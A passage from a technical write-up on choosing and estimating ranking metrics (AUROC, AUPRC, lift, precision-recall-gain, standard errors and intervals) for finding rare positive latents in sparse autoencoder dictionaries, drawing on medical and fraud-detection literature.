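| 10% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.05% | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Baygin and colleagues show the same fall in simulated data. They repeated each negative 99 times, which lowered prevalence from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

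This makes AUPRCs from different dictionaries hard to compare. Suppose three SAEs, with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, each contain 82 positives, and a score separates positives from negatives equally well in all three, with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUPRCs would be about 0.51, 0.30 and 0.15. They fall because the larger SAEs contain more negatives, so a search turns up more false positives. Someone comparing the AUPRCs might mistake this for the score separating positives from negatives less well in larger SAEs.

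In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) describe a working payment-fraud detector whose AUPRC fell over time. The share of fraudulent transactions also fell, so the AUPRC alone could not show whether the detector had become worse. In *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance between groups of patients, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) likewise treat precision-recall areas as unsuitable when the groups have different prevalences.

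Prevalence can change which score has the higher AUPRC. In the table, the 0.95 ranking has the higher AUPRC at 10% prevalence, but the 0.75 ranking does at 0.5%. The order reverses at a prevalence a little above 2%. Someone who chose between the two scores on a test set with 10% positives would choose the one that finds fewer positives in the first 100 tests of the full dictionary.

Part of the difference between prevalences is a floor that any ranking reaches. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, prove that the worst possible order, with every negative above every positive, still has an area of

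AUPRC_min = 1 + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) / p.

The minimum AUPRC is 0.31 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.005 at 1%, so balancing a test set with 1% positives by removing negatives raises the minimum by about 0.3. Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the minimum and rescaling so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. This helps when averaging over nearly balanced tasks, but it does little when positives are rare. For the ranking with an AUROC of 0.95, rescaling changes the AUPRC from 0.95 to 0.93 at 50% prevalence and leaves it at 0.30 at 1%.

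### Lift

A more common remedy is to divide by the chance level:

lift = AUPRC / p.

One can also divide precision at a threshold or at k by prevalence. The lift is then how many times more positives a researcher finds than in a random sample of the same size. The 0.95 ranking has about 31 positives in its top 100, and a random 100 would contain 0.5 on average, so its lift at k = 100 is about 60.

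Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, report lift for a model that detects 14 findings in chest X-rays, with prevalences from 0.2% to 17.5%. For an enlarged heart, which has a prevalence of 2.7%, the AUPRC is 0.184, which looks poor but is 6.8 times chance. The other lifts go down to 1.6, so the model ranks better than chance on all 14 findings. Lift is useful here because the AUPRCs alone would all look bad.

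Comparing lifts between findings is less reliable, because AUPRC cannot exceed 1 and so lift cannot exceed 1/p. The most common of the 14 findings has a prevalence of 17.5% and a maximum lift of 5.7, so even a perfect ranking of it would have a lower lift than the mediocre ranking for enlarged hearts. For the rarest finding, with 24 positives in 12,000 images, a random ranking already has an average lift of 1.4 by Manzhos and colleagues' formula.

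Lift also rises as prevalence falls, whereas AUPRC drops. For the 0.95 ranking, lift is 1.9 out of a possible 2 at 50% prevalence, 60 out of 200 at 0.5%, and about 170 out of 2,000 at 0.05%. Dividing each lift by its maximum just gives the AUPRC again. Boyd and colleagues object similarly to any normalization by the chance level, because the range of possible scores still depends on prevalence.

Lift at a fixed threshold is steadier when positives are rare. From the formula for precision,

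lift = TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR),

and this approaches TPR/FPR, which does not depend on prevalence, once p·TPR is much smaller than the FPR. At a recall of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.01, the lift is 40 at 0.5% prevalence and 49 at 0.05%, close to the limit of 50. At 50% prevalence it is 1.96. The lift of the whole area doesn't settle in this way for the 0.95 ranking, because TPR/FPR keeps rising towards the top of the list, and the top matters more as positives become rarer.

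### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, change the axes instead of dividing the area. They start from the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Calling every item positive gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, and any threshold with precision or recall below p has a lower F1 than that. They therefore rescale both quantities so that p becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, on a scale that suits harmonic means:

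precision gain = (precision − p) / [(1 − p)·precision] = 1 − [p/(1 − p)]·FP/TP,

recall gain = (recall − p) / [(1 − p)·recall] = 1 − [p/(1 − p)]·FN/TP.

The area under the resulting curve is AUPRG. Straight-line interpolation is correct on these axes, and a classifier that calls everything positive is at the same corner at any prevalence. If one varies the threshold in a particular way, the expected F1, rescaled like precision and recall, is a linear function of AUPRG. Flach and Kull find that AUPRC lacks such an interpretation.

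The change affects which model ranks first. Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. The best model by AUPRC differed from the best by AUPRG in 24% of the tasks, and from the best by AUROC in 29%.

At low prevalence, however, the new axes are a poor fit for a search. Substituting the rates for the counts gives

precision gain = 1 − FPR/TPR,

with no prevalence in it. At the threshold with recall 0.5 and FPR 0.01, precision gain is 0.98 whether precision is 0.98, as at 50% prevalence, or 0.02, as at 0.05%. Recall gain does depend on prevalence, so AUPRG does too. Siblini and colleagues call it "hardly usable" in extremely imbalanced settings because both gains crowd towards 1. (Their own remedy recalculates precision as if every test set had the same reference prevalence.) For the 0.95 and 0.75 rankings, treated as smooth curves, AUPRG is 0.92 and 0.50 at a prevalence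 of 50%. At 0.5% it is 0.999 and 0.997, a gap too small to notice, and the ranking with the worse shortlist is ahead.

AUPRG can also be undefined. Its area starts where recall equals the prevalence, and Sutariya and Petersen found that small, imbalanced samples often have no point at or below that recall. If the top-ranked latent is positive and has no ties, the curve's first point is at a recall of 1/m. This exceeds the prevalence, m/N, whenever m is less than √N, which for 16,384 latents means fewer than 128 positives. With 82 positives, the first point has a recall gain of 0.59, so more than half of the horizontal axis lies to its left. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox offers a partial area that starts at a chosen recall gain, which gives a defined value, but the gains remain crowded near 1.

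## Whether rarity is itself a reason to prefer AUPRC

Many researchers cite the rarity of positives as their reason for choosing AUPRC over AUROC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance because a low FPR may still mean many false positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which introduces a classifier for imbalanced data, says that abundant negatives may dominate AUROC, whereas AUPRC focuses on the positives.

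McDermott and colleagues argue that this advice is wrong as a general rule. They screened more than 1.5 million papers with language models, checked the results by hand, and found 424 that preferred AUPRC because of imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who compared the two curves but never argued for replacing one area with the other.

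Some papers in this group prefer AUPRC because its values are lower when positives are rare, which makes it seem less likely to overstate performance. McDermott and colleagues reply that AUROC could be lowered too. Raising it to the 20th power would turn 0.95 into 0.36 without changing the order of any models. A measure used to choose between models should be judged by which improvements raise it most, which is the subject of their theorems.

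### Both areas as averages over the positives

Pick a positive at random and call its score t. FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score above t, and S(t) is the share of all items that score above t, which McDermott and colleagues call the firing rate. As before, p is the prevalence. With E meaning the average over all positives, their first theorem is

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) · E[FPR(t) / S(t)].

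The first line restates the count of pairs. FPR(t) is the share of negatives that outrank a positive with score t, so its average over the positives is the share of pairs in the wrong order. The second line follows because AUPRC is the average of the precision at each positive's score. Precision at t is one minus the share of negatives among the items above t, and that share is (1 − p)·FPR(t)/S(t).

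The ten-item list from the first section, with positives in second and fifth place, shows the effect of dividing by S(t). Each positive counts as above its own threshold, as in average precision, and this choice matters in a list this short.

| Place of the positive | FPR | S | FPR / S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.25 | | 0.6875 |

AUROC is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and AUPRC is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6875 = 0.45, as before. Three negatives outrank the lower positive and one outranks the upper positive, so the lower positive accounts for three-quarters of the loss in AUROC. It accounts for only a little over half of the loss in AUPRC, because one negative in a list of two lowers precision (to 0.5) almost as much as three negatives in a list of five (to 0.4).

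The theorem also shows that AUROC and AUPRC both average over the positives and differ only in the weight they give each positive's FPR, so a focus on the positives is not a reason to prefer AUPRC.

### The value of correcting one mistake

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a positive directly below a negative. Swapping the two corrects it. The ten-item list contains two mistakes, and correcting either one gives these values:

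| Correction | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Swap places 4 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Their second theorem covers both columns. Besides the equal gains in AUROC, already discussed, it states that a correction nearer the top raises AUPRC by more. For average precision, the exact gain is easy to work out. Suppose the negative is in place k and the positive in place k + 1, there are m positives in the first k + 1 places, and there are M positives in all. Precision at the moved positive rises from m/(k + 1) to m/k, so

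gain in average precision = m / [M·k·(k + 1)].

In the dictionary with 82 positives, swapping a negative in place 1 with a positive in place 2 raises AUPRC by 0.006. With the 0.95 ranking, the same swap at places 9,000 and 9,001 raises it by about 0.00000001, roughly half a million times less.

The formula also shows that the AUPRC half of the theorem has exceptions. Take a list with four negatives, then four positives, a negative and a positive. Correcting the upper mistake raises average precision by 0.010, and correcting the lower one raises it by 0.011. The published proof accounts for the false positive that a swap removes, but not for the fall in S(t) when the positive moves up a place. Exceptions occur only when precision rises steeply further down the list, as it does here. With a useful score, precision normally falls down the list, so the theorem is still a good guide to how AUPRC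 behaves in practice.

Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula. AUPRC gives more weight to corrections near the top of the list whether the list is balanced or imbalanced, so McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on how the model will be used, not on imbalance.

In Richardson and colleagues' antibody data, about 27% of the items are positive. A state-of-the-art model beat a simple baseline by 0.89 to 0.87 on AUROC and by 0.74 to 0.65 on AUPRC. Imbalance doesn't explain the smaller gap in AUROC, since random resampling of the negatives leaves AUROC unchanged. Most of the better model's advantage was near the top of the ranking, and it led by 0.07 on the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 0.1.

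Rarity does, however, affect how much the choice between AUROC and AUPRC matters. AUPRC multiplies each positive's FPR by 1/S(t), and S(t) varies more along the list when positives are rare. In the 0.95 ranking at 50% prevalence, the FPR of the positive a tenth of the way down the positives gets about 10 times the weight of the FPR of the one nine-tenths of the way down. At 0.5% prevalence, it gets about 230 times the weight. AUROC weights them equally at any prevalence, so the two areas can disagree more when positives are rare.

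*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting missing connections in a network. On many of its imbalanced test sets, the methods' AUROC rankings correlated only weakly with their AUPRC rankings. The paper recommends AUPRC as the first choice, but a disagreement between the two measures doesn't show which one is right.

### Groups with different prevalences

McDermott and colleagues' most serious objection to AUPRC is about fairness. Suppose the items are people from two groups, and the scores in the group with fewer positives are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positive. According to their third theorem, as this group's prevalence tends to zero, the correction that raises AUPRC the most will almost certainly involve two people from the other group.

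When scores are calibrated, few members of a group with few positives can score high. If the group's prevalence is q, at most a fraction q/τ of its members can score above a threshold τ. With 1% positives, no more than 2% of the group can score above 0.5. The group with more positives then fills most of the top of the list, where correcting a ranking error raises AUPRC most.

The theorem proves less than it seems to, so the argument depends more on the experiments. In a list of fixed size, a group whose prevalence tends to zero ends up with no positives. Every remaining mistake then belongs to the other group, so choosing corrections by AUROC would favour that group too.

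In the simulated experiment, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, and the ranking started with an AUROC of about 0.85. McDermott and colleagues improved the ranking in two ways:

- With 200 items per group, they corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps. To imitate selection by AUROC they picked a mistake at random, since all are worth the same, and to imitate selection by AUPRC they picked the one with the highest score.
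- With 100 items per group, they tried a limited number of random reshufflings at each of 25 steps, moving items only a few places, and kept the one with the best AUROC or AUPRC.

Across 20 simulated datasets, selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC mainly improved the group with 5% positives, and in the reshuffling version it lowered the other group's AUROC. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of its size, because the low-prevalence group's AUROC depended on the ranks of only one or two positives (1% of 100 or 200 items).

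Results on real data were mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained decision-tree models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care, and split each by sex and by race. In each of the eight comparisons, they varied how much the training favoured one group. They tested whether better performance on the higher-prevalence group was more strongly associated with a high overall AUPRC than with a high overall AUROC. It was where the groups' prevalences differed most, but there was no consistent pattern where they were similar. The rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the size of the effect was 0.905. The most unequal pair had prevalences of 30.1% and 10.7%, and no group had fewer than 9% positives, so the experiments didn't test what happens when positives are rare.

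Coverage can be a concern, although fairness between latents is not. Suppose 70 of the dictionary's 82 positives belong to a family of 1,000 latents that fire on refusal phrases, and the other 12 are among the remaining 15,384 latents. Score A ranks the 70 first and scatters the other 12 at random. Score B alternates the 70 with negatives in the first 140 places and spreads the other 12 evenly between there and place 1,000.

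| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Positives in the top 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Positives in the top 1,000 | 71 | 82 |
| Of the 12 outside the family, in the top 1,000 | 1 | 12 |

A researcher who chose by AUPRC would pick score A. With 100 tests this is the better choice, since they would find none of the 12 with either score. With 1,000 tests they would miss nearly all of the 12 by using score A, which matters if the aim is to find every way the model can produce a behaviour.

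The result for people only partly carries over to latents. In the theorem, the low-prevalence group ranks lower because the scores are calibrated, but scores such as neighbour density are not probabilities and are not calibrated. If a score happened to rank the 12 first, that would also raise AUPRC. A family is at risk of neglect when it has few positives and they also score low.

### The case for AUROC in medical statistics

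Medical statisticians have defended AUROC most firmly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures for STRATOS, an initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods. Their review appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They write that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading", and that people who do so confuse imbalance with the consequences of errors. Imbalance describes the data, while the consequences depend on the decision being made. For example, a disease's rarity doesn't determine how expensive it is to check for.

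They also object that AUPRC mixes how well a model separates the classes with how useful it is. Leaving out true negatives implies an assumption about costs that nobody has stated or chosen. They make the same complaint about the partial AUROC, because the FPR that a doctor should tolerate depends on prevalence and recall. They recommend reporting AUROC for separation, along with net benefit, which includes the costs explicitly.

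Part of this argument is specific to medicine, where true negatives matter because patients benefit when a correct negative prediction spares them surgery. In a search through a dictionary, a true negative is a latent that nobody tests, and the researcher's only gain is having one fewer test to run. Van Calster and colleagues accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some uses outside medicine.

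Other medical researchers disagree with them. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) conclude that AUROC is insufficient for imbalanced clinical data, even after rebalancing, and ask for measures such as macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. Van Calster and colleagues rate F1 as the worst of their 32 measures on theoretical grounds, because a model with correct probabilities can score lower on F1 than a model with incorrect ones, and because F1 accounts for misclassification costs improperly.

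*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* argues for AUPRC using results on HER2, a tumour marker present on about 21% of its slides. The models had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74, which look passable, but AUPRCs of only 0.41 to 0.45, and at the default threshold they caught only 7% to 8% of the positives. The AUPRCs show that precision is poor, but the very low recall comes from the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more positives without changing the AUROC or AUPRC.

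A stronger reply is that AUROC makes an assumption about costs too. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use a 2009 result by Hand. Let a false positive cost c and a missed positive cost 1 − c, and let R(c) be the average cost per item when one uses the best threshold for that c. If the scores are calibrated, then

AUROC = 1 − E[R(s)] / [2p(1 − p)],

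where s is the score of a random item. In this average, each item's own score serves as the value of c, so the model being evaluated determines how much the different errors matter.

Calibrated scores average to the prevalence, so c averages 0.005 in the dictionary. At that value, a missed positive counts 199 times as much as a false find. Comparing calibrated scores by AUROC therefore gives most weight to situations in which checking takes very little effort, and the rarer the positives, the less effort it must take. Weighting every pair equally suits some searches much better than others.

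### The same prevalence with different costs

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how people will use a model, when missed positives are worse than false positives, and when a scarce resource must benefit several groups fairly. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are worse and fairness between groups is not at stake. Their example is a search for drug molecules in which only the most promising candidates go on to costly experiments. Testing latents by steering closely resembles this search.

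Some readers have taken their paper to support a general rule of preferring AUROC. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) cites it to justify focusing on AUROC, on the grounds that AUROC is robust to imbalance and AUPRC can lead to disparities. Like the rule of preferring AUPRC when positives are rare, this rule ignores how much false positives and false negatives matter in a given application.

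The better arguments for AUPRC have for some time been about the resources needed to act on a model's predictions. *Improving palliative care with deep learning*, a 2018 paper that McDermott and colleagues count among their 424, describes a model that identifies patients who may be near death, at a prevalence of 7%. The paper mentions imbalance, but its main reason for using average precision is that acting on each flagged patient takes resources, and precision measures how often that is worthwhile. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* selects models by average precision partly because a screening tool is used to act on the highest-ranked cases, and it also reports AUROC. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both, using AUROC for the whole ranking and average precision for the highest-ranked patients.

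To separate cost from rarity, one can hold prevalence fixed and vary the cost. Net benefit does this with an exchange rate between errors. For ovarian tumours, Van Calster and colleagues describe a rule that accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer correctly treated. In the dictionary, suppose a researcher accepts up to r wasted tests for each positive found. The value of a search is then

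net finds = TP − FP/r.

The table compares the 0.95 and 0.75 rankings from the earlier sections, assuming the researcher stops at the best place in each list. Prevalence is 0.5% throughout.

| Wasted tests accepted per positive (r) | Net finds, AUROC 0.95 | Net finds, AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24 | 41 |
| 35 | 41 | 41 |
| 199 | 62 | 41 |

The ranking with an AUROC of 0.75 has the higher AUPRC, 0.51 against 0.30, and is the better choice when wasted tests use a lot of resources, while the ranking with an AUROC of 0.95 is better when they use few. Positives are equally rare in every row, so rarity can't determine which measure to prefer. A team that has an automated test and wants to find every latent behind a dangerous behaviour should prefer the ranking with the higher AUROC here, even though only one latent in 200 is positive.

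Low prevalence still matters in practice, because when positives are rare, researchers can usually test only a small part of the list. If half of the dictionary's latents were positive, the top 100 in either ranking would be almost all positives, and the choice between rankings would hardly matter. At 0.5% prevalence, about 69 of the top 100 in the 0.95 ranking are negatives. Rare positives make such errors common at the top of the list, and the errors do more harm when few latents can be tested. AUPRC is sensitive to these errors, which is a good reason to prefer it to AUROC for most searches of this kind.

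A measure that suits the costs of a decision may still be too noisy to tell two scores apart. *Resolving Power* compares the measures by dividing each one's sampling error by how strongly it responds to a real improvement in the classifier. In its simulations, AUROC was generally better at distinguishing classifiers of similar quality, but AUPRC was better when the classifiers were very good.

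## How many labelled latents a reliable estimate needs

The noise in AUROC and AUPRC depends mainly on how many positives a researcher has labelled, and a random sample from a dictionary contains very few. In the dictionary with 82 positives among 16,384 latents, a random sample of 200 contains one positive on average. About 37% of such samples contain none, which leaves both measures undefined. The table shows how many random labels some modest aims require, and how many completions that means at Khan and colleagues' 800 per latent:

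| Aim | Random labels | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one positive, with 95% probability | 600 | 480,000 |
| Ten positives on average | 2,000 | 1.6 million |
| At least ten positives, with 95% probability | 3,000 | 2.4 million |
| Fifty positives on average | 10,000 | 8 million |

The last row would require testing 61% of the dictionary. Khan and colleagues labelled roughly 100 latents per experiment, and about 60% of random samples of 100 would contain no positive. Researchers can collect positives faster by testing latents that already look promising, but positives are then more common in the labelled set than in the dictionary.

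### The standard error of AUROC

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repeated samples. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for AUROC. With A for the AUROC, m for the number of positives and n for the number of negatives,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m·n).

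Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Researchers can estimate both from their data. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil suggest

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A),

which are exact if the scores follow negative exponential distributions.

At an AUROC of 0.9, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the three terms in the bracket are 0.09, 0.07 and 42.16. Dividing their sum by 9,900 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.065. Other samples give:

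| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.021 |

The second and fourth rows both use 1,000 labels, but the error in the fourth is a third as large because it has ten times as many positives. Adding negatives changes almost nothing. When negatives far outnumber positives, the third term dominates and the formula reduces to

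SE ≈ √[(Q₂ − A²)/m],

or 0.21/√m at an AUROC of 0.9. AUROC is the average, over the positives, of the share of negatives that each one outscores, and Q₂ − A² is the variance of that share. Extra negatives measure each positive's share more exactly, but the average still has only m values in it. The scarcer class therefore sets the error, and halving the error takes four times as many positives.

Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions hardly affects the standard error. This holds well when the two classes are about equal in size, but less well when positives are rare. Their formula can then overestimate the uncertainty. For the equal-width normal scores used in earlier sections, with 10 positives and 990 negatives, it gives a standard error of 0.065 when the actual value is 0.048. *Resolving Power* reports a simulation at 1% prevalence with an AUROC of 0.95, where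 the 95% interval ran from 0.929 to 0.967, while the formula gave 0.92 to 0.98. The formula can also underestimate the uncertainty. In the ranking with an AUROC of 0.75, half the positives are at the very top and the rest are scattered, so the share of negatives that each positive outranks varies more than the formula assumes. With ten positives, the standard error is 0.10 and the formula gives 0.09.

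Comparing two scores takes more positives than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 positives and 176 negatives per score. By the same calculation, a study with unlimited negatives would still need about 135 positives per score, and the dictionary has only 82. These figures assume a separate sample for each score. Interpretability researchers usually apply both scores to the same labelled latents, and Hanley and McNeil note that such paired comparisons are much more powerful.

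Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a symmetric 95% interval, which fails when the AUROC is close to 1. With ten positives and an AUROC of 0.95, the standard error is 0.048 and the upper limit is 1.04. Hanley and McNeil suggest calculating how many independent positive-negative pairs would give the same standard error, and using an asymmetric interval if fewer than about five of those pairs would be in the wrong order on average. Ten positives at an AUROC of 0.95 are equivalent to about 20 independent pairs, of which one would be in the wrong order. Reaching five such pairs takes about 50 positives, or 10,000 random labels.

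### Why AUPRC is more fragile

Suppose a sample of 200 latents contains one positive. Average precision is then one divided by the positive's rank:

| Rank of the positive | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.905 |

Falling by one place, from first to second, halves average precision and lowers AUROC by 0.005.

Manzhos and colleagues also derive the variance of average precision over random orders. With one positive among 200 latents, the standard deviation is 0.086, three times the mean of 0.029. One random order in 20 puts the positive in the top ten, which gives an average precision of at least 0.1, or a lift of at least 20.

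AUPRC is also more sensitive to errors in the score distributions. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) studies how to approximate both curves from a limited number of score quantiles, Q for each class. The error in the ROC area is at most of order 1/Q, whatever the class balance. Under extreme imbalance, the bound for the precision-recall area grows to roughly 1/(Q·r), where r is the number of positives per negative. In the dictionary, 1/r is 199. Typical errors may be much smaller than these upper limits, but the precision-recall bound grows for the same reason that AUPRC is noisy, which is that precision near the top of the list depends on the ratio of two small counts.

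### Small samples overstate AUPRC

An AUROC estimated from a random sample is correct on average, however small the sample. Average precision is usually too high. For the 0.95 ranking, whose AUPRC on the whole dictionary is 0.30, the average over random samples is approximately:

| Labelled latents | Positives among them | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.34 |
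| 16,384 | 82 | 0.30 |

A small sample can overstate precision because precision at a positive's rank counts the positive itself. In the full dictionary, a positive about 30% of the way down the ranked positives has about 36 negatives and 24 other positives above it, so precision at its rank is 0.41. A sample of 200 latents includes, on average, 0.4 of those 36 negatives. If this positive is the only one in the sample, it ranks first about two-thirds of the time and receives a precision of 1.

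Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, studied this bias in simulations. They compared eight ways of estimating AUPRC on scores drawn from three pairs of distributions, with 10,000 simulated samples per setting. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, most methods overestimated the true area, and no method was best for all three pairs. Average precision is one of the three methods they recommend, because its bias was relatively small and disappeared as the samples grew.

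They advise against fitting a normal distribution to each class and calculating the area from the fit. This method did very well when the scores were normal, but otherwise it converged to the wrong value. Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve*, are more favourable to a version that assumes only that some rescaling of the scores would make both classes normal. In small samples, it performed at least as well as the alternatives they tried, and its intervals remained reliable even when the scores were not normal.

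### Intervals for AUPRC

The two intervals that Boyd and colleagues recommend are simple to compute. The binomial interval treats the AUPRC, a, as if it were a proportion observed in m trials:

a ± 1.96·√[a(1 − a)/m].

m is the number of positives, not the total sample size, because each positive adds one level of recall to the curve. The logit interval applies the same calculation to ln[a/(1 − a)], with a standard error of 1/√[m·a(1 − a)], and then converts the limits back. Unlike the binomial interval's limits, these always lie between 0 and 1.

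A logit transformation also helps with AUROC. The table applies it to the 0.95 ranking, using Hanley and McNeil's standard error for AUROC. It assumes that the estimates happen to equal the true values, 0.95 and 0.30:

| Positives | Random labels | 95% interval for AUROC | 95% interval for AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.10 to 0.62 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
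| 50 | 10,000 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

With ten positives, the two intervals also include 0.75 and 0.51, the AUROC and AUPRC of the other ranking. A researcher who had spent 1.6 million completions could not tell from either interval which of the two rankings this was. With 50 positives, both intervals exclude the other ranking's values. (For a sample this large, the intervals are somewhat too wide as statements about this one dictionary, since the researcher has already labelled most of it.)

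MedCalc, a statistics program, cites Boyd and colleagues for its sample-size calculation. In its example, showing that an AUPRC of 0.55 is above 0.4 takes 43 positives. The example also includes 387 negatives, but only because the user entered a ratio of nine negatives per positive. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding 43 positives takes about 8,600 labels on randomly chosen latents. By the binomial formula, showing that the 0.95 ranking's AUPRC of 0.30 is above 0.20 would take 81 positives, which is all but one of the positives in the dictionary.

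In the simulations, intervals from both formulas contained the true AUPRC at least 95% of the time, even in samples with only 20 positives. Prevalence was always 10%, so the results do not guarantee the same coverage at a prevalence of 0.5%. Both formulas also fail at extreme values of average precision. For example, if the only positive ranks first, average precision is 1, so the binomial interval has zero width and the logit interval is undefined.

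### Bootstrap and DeLong intervals

Many researchers would use a bootstrap instead. It draws new samples from the labelled data with replacement, recomputes the measure on each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A stratified bootstrap draws positives and negatives separately, so every new sample has the original number of each. Stratification is necessary when positives are rare, because an ordinary bootstrap can leave them all out. If only one of 200 latents is positive, this happens in 37% of the new samples.

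Stratifying fixes that problem but hides the main source of error, which is the choice of positives. Suppose the one positive ranks tenth, for an AUROC of 0.955. Every stratified sample contains that same positive, so the results vary only with the negatives, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. This interval is too narrow because another positive from the same dictionary could have ranked first or hundredth. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which accounts for variation among positives, gives a standard error of about 0.15 for this sample.

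Adding positives improves the estimate slowly, though the number of different resamples of the positives grows quickly, from 10 with three positives to 126 with five and 92,378 with ten. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, describes a similar shortage of positives in credit ratings, where a bank may have up to 1,000 borrowers and fewer than 20 defaults in a year.

For AUPRC, Boyd and colleagues found that stratified bootstrap intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, though they got closer to 95% as the samples grew. This was partly because each resample repeats some items and omits others, so it behaves like a smaller dataset, and AUPRC estimates are biased on small datasets. The intervals were also sometimes too narrow. Ten-fold cross-validation, which computes AUPRC separately on ten parts of the data and builds an interval from the ten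 results, did worse. With 20 positives, each part has only about two. In some settings its intervals contained the true value less than 75% of the time, and in some they still fell short of 95% with 10,000 items.

DeLong's method is a common choice for AUROC. It needs no resampling and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. For each positive, it finds the share of negatives that the positive outscores, and for each negative, the share of positives that outscore it. Then

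SE² = (variance of the positives' shares)/m + (variance of the negatives' shares)/n.

When positives are rare, the first term again dominates, and the method has to estimate a variance from m values, which is impossible when there is only one positive. If every positive in the sample outranks every negative, all the shares are 1 and the standard error is zero, however few positives there are.

*Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) combines DeLong's variance with a logit transformation and reports coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 items in total. At 0.5% prevalence, however, 63 random latents would contain only 0.3 positives on average, which is too few. In one of the paper's examples, half the items are positive and the true AUROC is 0.9. An 80% chance that the lower confidence limit exceeds 0.85 then requires 412 items, including 206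 positives.

### Measuring a very low false-positive rate

The number of labelled negatives matters more for estimating the FPR at a strict threshold than for estimating AUROC. With 90 negatives, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.9 was nearly as low as with 9,990. But with 90 negatives, the smallest nonzero FPR a researcher can measure is 1/90, or 1.1%, which would mean about 180 false positives in the dictionary.

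If a threshold has a true FPR of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 negatives contains one false positive on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. The relative error of a count is about one divided by its square root, so measuring this FPR to within 20% takes about 25 false positives, or 25,000 negatives, which is more than the dictionary has. Showing only that an FPR is below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes fewer, about 3,000 negatives with no false positives, because solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 2,994.

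Zero false positives among 200 negatives is weak evidence of high precision, because by the same calculation the FPR could still be as high as 1.5%. If recall is 0.5, the dictionary would yield 41 true positives and up to 242 false positives, so precision could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. At an FPR of 0.1%, there would be 16 false positives and precision would be 72%.

### Removing one latent out of 240

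*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows how much a few latents can matter in SAE evaluations that ablate (switch off) a latent and measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities. In samples of 300 latents from nine released dictionaries, the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median, and the top 5% of latents accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect.

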